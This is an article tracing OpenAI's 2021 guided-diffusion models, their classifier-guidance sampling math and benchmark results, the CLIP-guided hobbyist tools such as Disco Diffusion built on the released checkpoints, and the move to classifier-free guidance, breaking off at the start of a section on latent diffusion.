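# Dhariwal and Nichol's guided-diffusion release and its influence on open image generation

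## What OpenAI released in 2021 and how it works

Guided-diffusion is a set of image-generating models, with the code for training and running them, made by Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol at the AI company OpenAI, which put it online for free in July 2021. The models are diffusion models, which are networks trained to remove noise from images. They make a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. The leading image generators had been generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones, until May 2021, when Dhariwal and Nichol's models scored better than the best GANs on the field's standard measure of image quality.

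Outsiders later used four parts of this work: the trained weights, the code, the network design and the sampling method. The weights, also called checkpoints, are files of learned parameters that let others run or adapt a model without paying to train it. The sampling method is the procedure that turns a network's predictions into a finished picture. The weights are useless without the matching network design, but the design, the code and the sampling method can each be used separately. Hobbyists who built free text-to-image tools depended on the weights, while Stable Diffusion, an open image model released in 2022, builds on the code.

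### Two papers, then the checkpoints

Nichol and Dhariwal's joint work became public on 18 February 2021 with *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021), which showed how to get good images out of a diffusion model in far fewer steps. OpenAI released the code, *improved-diffusion* (2021), on GitHub under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the software if they keep the licence notice with it. Eight checkpoints followed in a folder dated March 2021, five of them for images only 32 or 64 pixels wide. Nichol and Dhariwal had promised only code in the February abstract, but they added pre-trained models to that promise in the version for a July conference.

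In May, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) presented a larger network and a new way of steering it in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, along with a second body of code. Both this paper and their February paper, which lists Nichol first, credit the two as equal contributors. The new code, OpenAI's *guided-diffusion* (2021), is a modified copy of the February code and has the same MIT licence.

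For about two months outsiders had this code without the weights. Then, on 19 July 2021, unixpickle (2021), in *release models*, added download links for 15 checkpoint files to the project's front page. The GitHub account unixpickle belongs to Nichol. The files were:

- four diffusion models that take an ImageNet class label as input, for images of 64, 128, 256 and 512 pixels a side;
- one "unconditional" diffusion model at 256 pixels, which takes no label at all;
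- four classifiers, one for each of the four sizes, trained to recognise ImageNet classes in noisy images;
- two upsamplers, which enlarge a 64-pixel image to 256 pixels or a 128-pixel image to 512;
- four unlabelled models of a single subject at 256 pixels: one for bedrooms, one for cats and two for horses.

The bedroom, cat and horse models were trained on LSUN, a 2015 dataset scraped from the internet with over a million images of each subject. The other models were trained on the 2012 subset of ImageNet, which has roughly a million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, many of them animals and plants. People appear in ImageNet mostly by accident, as in the class for the tench, a freshwater fish, where many photographs show anglers holding one up. The model card, a document covering the models' data, limits, intended use and some tests for misuse, warned that human faces often came out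 badly.

None of the 15 files took text as input. A user could request an ImageNet class, such as Pembroke Welsh corgi, but could not type a sentence. The files were easy to obtain. The unconditional model, for example, is 2.21 gigabytes, based on the copy in *openai-guided-diffusion*, which devilops later uploaded to the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

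Training begins with a real photograph, x₀, and a randomly chosen step number t, typically between 1 and 1,000. The training program mixes the photograph with random noise ε in a proportion that depends on t:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The number ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. When ᾱₜ is 0.25, for example, each pixel is half its original value plus 0.87 times a random draw. The network receives the noisy image and the step number and predicts the noise. Its error is the squared difference between the true noise and its prediction, ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖², and training lowers that error over hundreds of millions of examples. Jonathan Ho and colleagues had established this method in 2020.

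To make a new image, the sampler runs the process backwards. It starts from an image of pure random noise and asks the network what noise it detects. From the answer it computes a mean μ for the next, slightly cleaner image:

μ = (1/√αₜ) · (xₜ − (βₜ/√(1 − ᾱₜ)) · ε_θ(xₜ, t))

Here βₜ is the variance of the noise that step t adds in the forward direction, αₜ is 1 − βₜ, and ᾱₜ is the product of the α values up to t. The sampler then draws the next image from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance Σ, and repeats. The steps have to be small because the true distribution of the cleaner image given the noisier one is close to normal only when little noise separates them.

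This is slow. The February models had 4,000 steps, and a single image took several minutes on a modern graphics card. Nichol and Dhariwal found that much of the trouble lay in Σ. Ho and colleagues had fixed it in advance at one of two values, β or a smaller quantity β̃, the upper and lower bounds on the correct variance. With thousands of steps the two bounds nearly coincide, so the choice hardly matters. With few steps they drift apart, and a fixed choice does damage. The remedy was to have the network output a number v for every pixel and colour value, and to set the variance between the bounds accordingly:

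Σ = exp(v · log β + (1 − v) · log β̃)

The noise-prediction error does not depend on Σ, the variance of each denoising step, so Nichol and Dhariwal added a second term to the training objective, a bound on the likelihood of the data. They gave this term a weight of 0.001 so that it would not disturb the noise prediction. A network trained this way on 4,000 steps could skip most of them when sampling, without retraining. With 100 steps, it produced images close to its best quality in seconds.

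"Quality" here means Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the basis for most claims about these models. Researchers feed a large batch of generated images and a large batch of real ones through Inception-V3, an image classifier, and record its internal features. They then summarise each batch by the mean and spread of those features and measure the distance between the two summaries. A lower score is better. FID measures images as a group, so a model that produces the same perfect image repeatedly will score badly. The score also depends on the number of images used. Nichol and Dhariwal noted that going from 10,000 generated images to 50,000 lowered it by about 2 points, with no change in the model.

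Their other change was to the noise schedule, the rate at which ᾱₜ falls. Ho's linear schedule destroyed small images so early that skipping the first fifth of the backward process barely reduced image quality. A schedule shaped like a squared cosine destroyed them more evenly and lowered FID on 64-pixel ImageNet from 31.3 to 27.0 in a short training run. This change was less lasting than the learned variances, as Dhariwal and Nichol's May models kept the cosine schedule only at 64 pixels and returned to the linear one for every larger size.

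### The network design

By February, diffusion models captured the variety of real images better than GANs, but they still had much worse FID scores on 256-pixel ImageNet. Dhariwal and Nichol attributed the gap to two advantages of GANs: researchers had spent years refining their networks, and GANs could trade variety for more convincing individual images. The May paper addresses each in turn.

Dhariwal and Nichol started from a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image through a series of layers, enlarges it again, and passes detail across between layers of equal size. At 16×16, one of the smaller sizes, an attention layer let distant parts of the picture influence each other. They altered one feature at a time, trained each variant on 128-pixel ImageNet, and compared it with a baseline that scored 15.33 after 700,000 training iterations and 13.21 after 1.2 million.

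| Change to the baseline | FID change at 700,000 | FID change at 1.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| More layers, fewer channels | −0.21 | −0.48 |
| Four attention heads, up from one | −0.54 | −0.82 |
| Attention at 32×32, 16×16 and 8×8 | −0.72 | −0.66 |
| Resizing blocks borrowed from BigGAN | −1.20 | −1.21 |
| Rescaled residual connections | +0.16 | +0.25 |
| Heads, attention sizes and BigGAN blocks together | −3.14 | −3.00 |

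The most useful single change came from BigGAN, the model Dhariwal and Nichol were trying to beat. Measured separately at 700,000 iterations, the three changes they combined improved FID by a total of 2.46 points, and using them together improved it by somewhat more. Making the network deeper also helped, but it slowed training so much that a wider network reached the same score sooner, so they left out the extra depth.

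The design had also included adaptive group normalization from the start. This component gives each block of the network information about the current step and class by scaling and shifting the block's internal values. When Dhariwal and Nichol replaced it with the simple addition that Ho and colleagues had used, FID rose from 13.06 to 15.08. They named the finished design ADM, for "ablated diffusion model". An ablation is a test that changes or removes one part to see what it contributes. The 256-pixel version of ADM has 554 million parameters.

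### Classifier guidance

GANs' other advantage was that they could trade variety for fidelity, which diffusion models had no working way to do. Dhariwal and Nichol tried two ways of sampling with less randomness, as people do with language models, but even a 2 per cent reduction produced smooth, blurry pictures.

Their answer was to bring in a classifier. Suppose the user wants an image of class y. Bayes' rule makes the probability of an image given the class proportional to p(x) · p(y|x): how plausible the image is, times how confidently a classifier would assign it to the class. Take logarithms, then gradients with respect to the image, and the product becomes a sum:

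∇log p(x|y) = ∇log p(x) + ∇log p(y|x)

Dieleman (2022) explains in *Guidance* that a diffusion model supplies the gradient of log p(x), the direction in which an image becomes more plausible. A classifier supplies the direction in which the image better matches a given label, so combining it with an unconditional diffusion model produces a conditional model without retraining the large network.

In the sampler this comes down to one small correction at each step. Without guidance, the next image x has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance Σ, so the logarithm of its probability is

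−½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) + constant.

If the step is small, log p(y|x) is close to a straight line over the range where x is likely to fall, and a first-order approximation around μ is enough:

log p(y|x) ≈ (x − μ)ᵀ g + constant, where g is the gradient of log p(y|x) at μ.

Adding the two expressions and completing the square gives

−½ (x − μ − Σg)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ − Σg) + constant,

which is again a normal distribution with the same variance, its mean now at μ + Σg. So the sampler computes the classifier's gradient, multiplies it by the variance, adds it to the mean and carries on as before. The correction is large where the step's variance is large, and it shrinks towards the end as the image settles.

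Dhariwal and Nichol also multiplied the gradient by a number s, the guidance scale, so that the mean moves by s · Σ · ∇log p(y|x). Since s · log p(y|x) is the logarithm of p(y|x)ˢ, this raises the classifier's probability to the power s. Suppose two images are equally likely under the diffusion model, but the classifier gives one a probability of 0.9 of being a corgi and the other 0.5. At s = 1, guided sampling makes the first image 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely as the second. At s = 10, the factor is 1.8¹⁰, about 357. Images with middling classifier probabilities therefore become very rare at high scales, which removes some legitimate variety.

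The finished pictures need not follow p(x) · p(y|x)ˢ exactly, because the sampler applies guidance to noisy images at every step, and the distribution is different at each noise level. Dieleman added a correction saying this after the Twitter user RiversHaveWings pointed it out.

Dhariwal and Nichol used DDIM, a method by Jiaming Song and colleagues, to sample quickly in 25 steps. DDIM adds no new noise during sampling, so it has no random step whose mean could be shifted. Dhariwal and Nichol instead subtracted √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ∇log p(y|xₜ) from the noise prediction.

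Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had described the basic idea in 2015, and Yang Song and colleagues had used it on small images in 2020. Dhariwal and Nichol demonstrated it at scale and discovered how much the results depended on the guidance scale, s. When they used an unconditional ImageNet model to generate corgis with s = 1, the classifier gave the finished images about a 50 per cent probability of being corgis, but they did not look like corgis to a human viewer. At s = 10, the probability rose to nearly 100 per cent and the images showed recognisable corgis.

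The method needs a classifier that works on noisy images, because the image is largely noise for most of the sampling process. Ordinary classifiers are trained only on clean photographs, so Dhariwal and Nichol trained their own on noisy images, using the half of the ADM network that shrinks the image. These are the four classifiers in the July release. Dieleman regarded this requirement as the main reason the method was impractical for general use, because training a conditional generator might be easier than training a special classifier. He added that most of an image's content is irrelevant to its label, so a classifier's gradient can point in arbitrary directions, some of which fool the classifier without improving the picture.

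### Results on ImageNet

On 256-pixel ImageNet, the guided model reached an FID of 4.59, against 6.95 for BigGAN-deep, the strongest GAN in the comparison. Without guidance, the same ADM network scored 10.94, worse than the GAN. The table shows how the guidance scale affects two models, one trained with class labels and one without. Precision, a measure of fidelity, is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones. Recall, a measure of variety, is the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones.

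| Trained with labels | Guidance scale | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | none | 26.21 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| No | 1 | 33.03 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| No | 10 | 12.00 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Yes | none | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Yes | 1 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Yes | 10 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

The best guidance scale depends on whether the model was trained with labels. For the model trained with labels, raising the scale from 1 to 10 improves precision slightly but sharply reduces recall and doubles FID, where lower is better. The model trained without labels needs the stronger setting, and weak guidance made its FID worse than no guidance. OpenAI therefore set the scale to 10 in the sample command for the unconditional checkpoint and to 1 in the command for the conditional one.

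"Beat" in the paper's title needs a qualification. BigGAN-deep had higher precision than the guided model (0.87 to 0.82) but much lower recall (0.28 to 0.52). Dhariwal and Nichol judged single images from the two models to be about equally good, but the diffusion model also produced less typical ones, such as a tench with nobody holding it. The measurement is also somewhat circular. The method pushes images towards whatever an ImageNet classifier recognises, and FID, precision and recall are all computed using Inception-V3, which is itself an ImageNet classifier. That does not explain away a lead of more than two FID points, but it is a reason not to read too much into small differences.

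Combining guidance with an upsampler lowered the FID further, to 3.94 at 256 pixels and 3.85 at 512. Newer methods reach much lower scores in far fewer steps. At 256 pixels, the W-Flow method of *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) reaches 1.29 in one step, whereas guidance alone took 250 steps to reach 4.59. *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11* (2026) reaches 1.11 in a few steps.

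The main weakness in 2021 was speed. In the conference version of the paper, Dhariwal and Nichol wrote that each pass through their network took 5 to 20 times as long as a pass through a competing GAN, which needs only one pass per image. At 250 passes, an image took 1,250 to 5,000 times as long. The DDIM sampler cut the number of passes to 25, with an FID of 5.44, which was still better than BigGAN-deep's.

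### What a free checkpoint was worth

Training took more compute than running the models, and people who downloaded them could skip it. Dhariwal and Nichol measured training in V100-days, each a day's work by one Nvidia V100, the data-centre graphics card they used. The labelled 256-pixel model took 916 V100-days and its classifier another 46, for a total of 962. The figure of 916 comes from 1.98 million iterations of 256 images each, or about 507 million images, processed at 6.4 images a second per card. One machine with eight V100s would have needed four months. The unconditional model ran for about as many iterations at the same batch size, so it must have taken close to 916 V100-days too.

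Other models in the release took less compute to train, including the cat model at 92 V100-days and a horse model at 116. The combination that took the most, a guided 128-pixel model with the upsampler to 512, needed 1,914 V100-days. The 256-pixel version of BigGAN-deep had needed an estimated 128 to 256. A small guided model with a briefly trained upsampler took 126 V100-days and reached an FID of 4.93, a slightly worse result. Even that meant four months of training on one card, which was out of reach for most people working at home, though they could run the finished model.

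The finished models did not understand language. Near the end of the paper, Dhariwal and Nichol proposed conditioning a diffusion model on a caption with "a noisy version of CLIP". CLIP, which OpenAI had released earlier in 2021, scores how well an image matches a piece of text, and other people were already using it to steer GANs. In the guidance formula, the caption would replace the class label y and CLIP's score would replace log p(y|x), while the compute-intensive diffusion model would stay the same. However, the public version of CLIP had been trained on clean images, and none of the 15 files released in July was a CLIP trained on noisy ones.

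## How hobbyists turned the checkpoints into text-to-image tools

By July 2021 hobbyists had been steering other image generators with CLIP for half a year. According to *Alien Dreams*, a blog post from that summer, the Twitter user advadnoun steered BigGAN in a program called The Big Sleep within weeks of CLIP's release on 5 January, and advadnoun and Katherine Crowson began using a newer GAN, VQGAN, around early April. This method, later described in *VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022), repeatedly adjusts the GAN's input so that the picture scores better against the text. The paper's experiments used 400 adjustments per picture.

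### Crowson's notebooks

OpenAI's checkpoints gave these hobbyists a stronger generator to steer. Crowson, who posts as RiversHaveWings, had a working method on 25 July 2021, six days after the checkpoints came out. The date comes from an account written more than a year later by EleutherAI, a volunteer research group organised on Discord that included Crowson. The exact day therefore rests on an insider's recollection, but the speed is plausible because the code had already been public for about two months.

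Crowson released the method as notebooks for Google Colab, a service that runs code on Google's graphics cards through a web page. One notebook used OpenAI's unconditional 256-pixel checkpoint unchanged, and another used a 512-pixel checkpoint Crowson had adapted. Both relied on OpenAI's weights, network design, code and guided sampling, and replaced only the classifier. EleutherAI conceded that the pictures were clearly worse than those from DALL-E, OpenAI's unreleased text-to-image model, but its members had saved tens or hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours of training.

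### One step of CLIP guidance

Unlike Dhariwal and Nichol's classifiers, the public CLIP had no training on noisy images, so the notebooks gave it a cleaner picture to score.

The calculation is easiest to follow in a later copy of Disco Diffusion, a tool that grew out of Crowson's notebooks. The copy belongs to an open-source image-generation toolkit, and the guidance code is in OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmagic.models.editors.disco_diffusion.guider*. At step t the network predicts the noise in the current image xₜ. Rearranging the mixing formula used in training gives an estimate of the finished picture:

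x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε_θ(xₜ, t)) / √ᾱₜ

The program then blends this estimate with the noisy image:

x_in = f · x̂₀ + (1 − f) · xₜ, where f = √(1 − ᾱₜ)

At the start of a run, f is almost 1, so the blend CLIP receives is almost entirely the estimate. When ᾱₜ is 0.25, the blend is 87 per cent estimate and 13 per cent noisy image. By the last steps, it is almost entirely the current image, which is nearly clean by then. The noise in xₜ has strength f, so its strength in the blend is f(1 − f), which never exceeds 0.25, and CLIP therefore never receives anything close to pure noise.

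Next the program cuts patches out of the blend and resizes each one to CLIP's input size, usually 224 pixels a side. Some patches cover the whole picture and others are random crops. By default, each batch has 12 whole-picture patches and 4 crops during the first 40 per cent of the noise schedule, when the layout forms. After that it has 4 whole-picture patches and 12 crops, which favours detail. With four batches per step, CLIP scores 64 patches at each step. The program also flips, tilts, shifts and recolours the patches at random.

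CLIP turns each patch into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and does the same with the prompt. The two embeddings point in similar directions when image and text match. If θ is the angle between them, the patch's loss is

2 · arcsin²(‖u − v‖ / 2) = θ²/2

where u and v are the embeddings scaled to length 1. A smaller loss means a better match. Users can enter several prompts with different weights, including negative ones for things they do not want, and the program adds up the weighted losses. It then averages over the patches and multiplies by a guidance scale s:

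L = s · (average of θ²/2) + penalties

The penalties discourage faults that CLIP's score does little to prevent. A smoothness penalty grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels. A range penalty grows when the estimated picture contains colour values too high or too low to display, and a similar saturation penalty applies to the blend. A user who supplies a starting picture can also penalise differences from it.

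Finally, the program computes g = −∇L, the change to xₜ that would reduce the loss fastest, by working backwards through CLIP, the patches, the blend and the diffusion network. This g replaces the classifier's gradient, and guided sampling continues as before. As a safeguard, the program limits the average size of g to 0.05 by default. Once g reaches the limit, raising s no longer makes it larger and only gives the prompt more weight relative to the penalties.

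CLIP guidance has a looser mathematical justification than classifier guidance, because the angle between CLIP's image and text embeddings is not the logarithm of a probability and Bayes' rule does not strictly apply. The guidance scales are also not comparable. Dhariwal and Nichol used 1 or 10, while the CLIP tools typically used 1,000 or more.

The patches deal with a problem that the blend leaves unsolved. Crowson and colleagues had found with VQGAN that CLIP's gradient on a single image is erratic. Early diffusion estimates are probably harder for CLIP, because they are blurry, unlike the photographs it learned from. Many small pixel changes can raise CLIP's score without making the picture look more like the prompt, much as Dieleman had warned about classifiers. Such a change tends to depend on exact pixel positions, so it may raise the score of one patch and do nothing for a shifted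 or flipped one. But if the prompt asks for a lighthouse, adding a visible one improves the score of most patches. Averaging over the patches cancels much of the erratic part of the gradient and keeps what they have in common. A crop can also cut out the object the prompt asks for, but Crowson and colleagues reported that this caused no trouble in practice.

### The 512-pixel checkpoint and the secondary model

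OpenAI released its 512-pixel model only in a version that needs an ImageNet class at every step. The class pulls the image towards its subject, such as a tench, regardless of the prompt. An early workaround was to pick a random class at each step. This option was still in the Disco Diffusion notebook that htoyryla (2022) copied for *Basic disco diffusion with masks, command line only*.

Crowson removed the labels by fine-tuning the checkpoint for 8,100 steps. This was done to improve guidance by CLIP or any other classifier not tied to ImageNet, according to the model card *512x512 diffusion (unconditional ImageNet)*. The fine-tuning took little work compared with the original training, but it required access to the weights. The new checkpoint is also under the MIT licence.

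Crowson also trained a much smaller "secondary model" to reduce the time and memory needed to compute the gradient. Without it, OpenMMLab's version runs the large diffusion network twice per step, once to denoise the image and once to estimate the clean picture for CLIP, and then works backwards through the second run. With it, the sampling loop in OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmagic.models.editors.disco_diffusion.disco* runs the large network only once per step, forwards only. The small model estimates the clean picture, and the gradient passes through that model instead. Its estimate is cruder, so the picture can lose some detail.

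### Disco Diffusion

Other people began editing the notebooks almost immediately. Daniel Russell retuned the settings for 15 to 100 steps instead of 1,000. Dango233 and nshepperd improved the quality of short runs, and Vark added code for scoring each picture with several CLIP models at once. The program adds the models' gradients, so a change that exploits a flaw in only one model has less influence.

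On 29 October 2021 a user called Somnai released the first version of Disco Diffusion, adding a friendlier interface and automatic saving of prompts and settings. The project's page, *Disco Diffusion*, describes it as a "frankensteinian amalgamation of notebooks, models and techniques", and its changelog has entries from more than a dozen contributors.

| Version | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
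| v1 | 29 October 2021 | Simpler interface, saved settings |
| v2 | 22 November 2021 | Crowson's secondary model |
| v3 | 24 December 2021 | Dango233's method of cutting patches |
| v4 and v4.1 | January 2022 | Zooming, prompts that change over time, video input |
| v5 | 20 February 2022 | 3D animation |
| v5.1 | 30 March 2022 | Faster, smoother 3D animation |
| v5.2 | 10 April 2022 | Virtual-reality video |
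| v5.3 | 10 June 2022 | Symmetrical pictures, a larger CLIP model |
| v5.4 | 14 June 2022 | Smoother video conversion, custom diffusion models |
| v5.5 | 11 July 2022 | Pixel art, watercolour and pulp science-fiction models |
| v5.6 | 13 July 2022 | A portrait model |
| v5.7 | 31 December 2022 | A repair to 3D animation |

Animation used the existing diffusion models. The sampler can take a picture, add noise up to an intermediate level and denoise from there, which keeps the layout but changes the details. For a zoom, the program enlarges the previous frame slightly and uses it as the next starting picture. Adam Letts's 3D mode estimates how far away each part of the frame is, using two existing depth-estimation networks, then moves a virtual camera through the scene. Video input uses the frames of a real film as starting pictures.

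All of this still ran on OpenAI's code. htoyryla's copy of the v5.4 notebook downloads a modified version of guided-diffusion and calls its functions to build the network. But from v5.4 on, users could swap in their own diffusion weights.

### Community fine-tunes

Several of the new models came from the user KaliYuga. On 1 June 2022 KaliYuga_ai (2022) announced Pixel Art Diffusion as free and open-source. According to the model card by KaliYuga-ai, it was trained on about 4,100 hand-picked pieces of pixel art. That would be far too few to train such a network from scratch, so the model was almost certainly a fine-tune of an existing checkpoint. Anyone may use the pictures without credit, but the terms are stricter than OpenAI's MIT licence in one respect, because anyone who builds the model into a tool or product must visibly credit KaliYuga and link to KaliYuga's Twitter and Patreon pages.

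KaliYuga also made the watercolour and science-fiction models in v5.5. Felipe3DArtist made the portrait model in v5.6, a 512-pixel model trained on faces, the subject OpenAI's checkpoints handled worst. Another user, Emily S, fine-tuned the 512-pixel ImageNet model on OpenImages, a broader collection of photographs.

In May 2022, the artist Nathan Shipley tested how far a checkpoint could move from its original subject by fine-tuning OpenAI's 256-pixel bedroom model separately on Cubist art, figure drawings and the daily pictures of the digital artist Beeple, then steering the results with CLIP (*Diffusion Explorations 011*, 2024). Shipley compared the Beeple model with OpenAI's unconditional ImageNet model on the prompt "A sphere from the future", and charted samples from different stages of training to find out how long fine-tuning needs. The published results are pictures without scores,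 so they show that the style carried over but not how well each model followed its prompt. They also show that the bedroom model's weights were useful for teaching a network Cubism, although bedrooms had nothing to do with it.

### Running the tools

The notebooks let hobbyists use Colab instead of owning a powerful graphics card, but those who worked on their own machines still needed one. nerdyrodent's *CLIP-Guided-Diffusion*, a local version run on an Nvidia RTX 3090, typically used 10 gigabytes of memory for 256-pixel images and 18 for 512-pixel ones. Extra CLIP models used more memory. KaliYuga tested combinations of them in *Model Comparison Study for Disco Diffusion v. 5* and found that the largest would not run even on Colab Pro, Google's paid service.

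Two versions are available on Replicate, a website that runs models for a fee. Mullis's *CLIP Guided Diffusion* typically takes up to 6 minutes per run on an Nvidia T4, a modest data-centre card, and costs about $0.08. The other, *Clip-Guided-Diffusion*, takes up to 14 minutes and costs about $0.18. Disco Diffusion could take from five minutes to an hour or more, depending on the settings and the card.

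Repeated steps took up most of the time, and users disagreed about how many they could skip. Russell had aimed for 100 or fewer. *CLIP Guided Diffusion*, a log of two test runs from October 2021, compared two samplers at 100 steps on the prompt "a red ball". DDIM appeared to do better, but according to the log, going below 250 steps is risky in general.

Mullis and Crowson also treated the early steps differently. Mullis, writing as afiaka87, later added a fast mode to *CLIP Guided Diffusion* that skips CLIP guidance for the first 20 per cent of steps, on the grounds that pure noise does not benefit from it. It then uses CLIP at every fourth step through the middle half of the run and at every step in the last 30 per cent. Crowson's later rewrite instead slows down at the start, because guidance disturbs the image most when the noise level is high. Mullis was trying to save seconds and Crowson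 to improve the picture, so both choices could be right for their purpose.

Results were unpredictable. Mullis warned that some captions needed their own values for the guidance scale and the smoothness and range penalties. The 64-pixel checkpoint worked best with a guidance scale of around 5, while the others needed 1,000 to 2,000, and Mullis could not explain why. It was also the only size for which OpenAI had kept the cosine noise schedule. Disco Diffusion sometimes produced completely black images until v3 fixed a numerical error.

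The training data also limited what the tools could draw. Mullis found that the pictures were heavily biased towards ImageNet, so concrete, photographic captions worked better than abstract ones, and the names of ImageNet classes worked very well. Users could enter any sentence, but one far from ImageNet's subjects was less likely to produce a convincing picture, because CLIP could recognise far more than the diffusion model had learned to draw.

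### Who used them

Public counts give only a rough idea of the audience, because they measure runs and stars rather than people and leave out the many copies of the notebooks on Colab. Mullis's version on Replicate has had 43,000 runs. At six minutes each, those runs would take about 180 days on one T4, a fifth of the 916 days that training OpenAI's labelled 256-pixel model would take on one V100, a more powerful card. By July 2024, the Disco Diffusion repository on GitHub had 7,449 stars and 1,133 forks, or personal copies, according to Ecosyste.ms, which indexes open-source projects.

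Working artists also used the tools. Shipley was making portraits with Crowson's and Russell's notebooks by October 2021 and with Disco Diffusion by February 2022. Researchers and companies also took an interest in the developers. EleutherAI recalls that Stability AI, the company associated with Stable Diffusion, hired most of the people in its community who had experience with text-to-image models, so text-to-image research gradually left its Discord server.

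### From current tool to museum piece

CLIP guidance soon looked slow next to models trained directly on captions, such as OpenAI's *GLIDE* (2021). Mullis now tells visitors to use GLIDE checkpoints instead, which he describes as much faster and more reliable. Others kept CLIP guidance but changed the generator. Dango233 and apolinario's *Majesty Diffusion* uses CLIP to steer a latent diffusion model, which works on a compressed version of the image, so it no longer needs OpenAI's 2021 weights.

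Crowson returned to the original method in May 2023 with *CLIP Guided Diffusion, version 2*. It adjusts the step size automatically and raises the guidance scale in proportion to the picture's area, so a 1024-by-768-pixel picture gets three times the scale of a 512-by-512 one. The default model is still the checkpoint from the 8,100-step fine-tune. The rewrite attracted little attention, with 42 stars by April 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *CLIP Guided Diffusion* entry.

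The last recorded change to Disco Diffusion's repository was in July 2023. In 2025, EleutherAI's *clip-guided-diffusion* demo on Hugging Face showed only a runtime error. As of 2026, Mullis's command-line tool is still available, and a working demo called *CLIP-Guided Diffusion* lets visitors watch noise turn into a picture one step at a time. The account that hosts it, Media Synthesis Museum, describes the demo as an attempt to keep the method alive.

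## What later open image models took from the code

The hobbyists' tools needed OpenAI's weights. The open models that replaced them had new weights, but their developers kept much of the code, the network design or the sampling method. CLIP guidance fell out of use. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues compared it with a simpler method in *GLIDE*, their text-to-image model of late 2021, and the simpler method gave better results.

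### Why CLIP guidance gave way

Classifier-free guidance, which Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans of Google had presented at a 2021 workshop, prevailed over Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier guidance. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) raises two objections to the earlier method. It needs an extra classifier trained on noisy images, and it resembles an adversarial attack, in which someone alters an image slightly to mislead a classifier. Some of the improvement in FID might therefore have come from misleading the classifier used to compute it.

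Classifier-free guidance uses one network that can predict noise with or without a caption. During training, the program replaces a random share of the captions c with an empty one, ∅. During sampling, the network makes both predictions at each step, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

ε̂ = ε_θ(xₜ, ∅) + s · (ε_θ(xₜ, c) − ε_θ(xₜ, ∅))

Suppose the network predicts noise of 0.1 for a pixel without the caption and 0.2 with it. At s = 1, the sampler uses the prediction with the caption, 0.2. At s = 3, it uses 0.1 + 3 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.4.

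Classifier-free guidance is close to the classifier guidance it replaced. A diffusion model's noise prediction is approximately −√(1 − ᾱₜ) times the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy image. By Bayes' rule, log p(x|c) − log p(x) equals log p(c|x) plus a constant, so the difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions is approximately −√(1 − ᾱₜ) · ∇log p(c|xₜ). Dhariwal and Nichol's DDIM sampler made the same correction, but took the gradient from a separate classifier. The match is only approximate because, as Ho and Salimans note, the difference between two trained networks' predictions is generally not the gradient of any classifier. A step in that direction is therefore not an adversarial attack on a classifier.

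*Generative Models* (2026), a survey of the field, traces the better results of classifier-free guidance to a weakness of classifiers that Dieleman had also noticed. A classifier can ignore most of an image, while a model that generates images from captions has to account for the whole picture. Classifier-free guidance requires a second pass through the network at each step and a model trained on captions. Hobbyists had no such model in July 2021, but CLIP guidance let them work without one.

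### GLIDE's comparison

GLIDE used the ADM design for 64-pixel images, widened to about 2.3 billion parameters, with a text encoder of another 1.2 billion. The encoder turns the caption into a list of vectors. The last vector replaces ADM's class label, and every attention layer also receives the full list. A second model, with 1.5 billion parameters, enlarges the result to 256 pixels. After the main training run, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues fine-tuned the model with 20 per cent of the captions left empty so it could use classifier-free guidance.

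For a fair test, they also trained a CLIP model on noisy images, as Dhariwal and Nichol had proposed in May. Human judges then compared pairs of pictures for realism and for match to the caption, with 1,000 comparisons for each question. The results are Elo scores, the rating system used in chess:

| Question | No guidance | CLIP guidance | Classifier-free guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which picture looks more realistic? | −88.6 | −73.2 | 82.7 |
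| Which picture fits the caption better? | −106.2 | 29.3 | 110.9 |

These scores imply that classifier-free guidance would beat CLIP guidance about 71 per cent of the time on realism and 62 per cent on matching captions, counting ties as half a win. CLIP guidance helped pictures match their captions but made them hardly more realistic than unguided ones.

Unlike the human raters, an automated test that used CLIP to score how well each picture matched its caption rated CLIP guidance much higher. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues suspected that CLIP guidance was producing images that fool CLIP. The human results support this, although the guidance and the scoring used different CLIP models, so the two models would need to share weaknesses. That is plausible because their training data overlapped.

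The hobbyists' version, which used the public CLIP, would probably have done worse still. In a separate comparison, GLIDE's noise-trained CLIP gave better results than the public one, without the random crops and penalties that Crowson's notebooks relied on. Judges also preferred GLIDE to DALL-E 87 per cent of the time for realism and 69 per cent for matching the caption, even when CLIP had first selected DALL-E's best images. OpenAI released only a smaller GLIDE trained on filtered data, so others still had reason to build a full-strength open model.

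### Latent diffusion

That model came from CompVis, a German university group then at Munich and Heidelberg. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) starts from the problem of how much computation models like ADM need. Most of the information in a digital image is fine detail that people barely notice, but a pixel-based diffusion model has to process all of it at every step.

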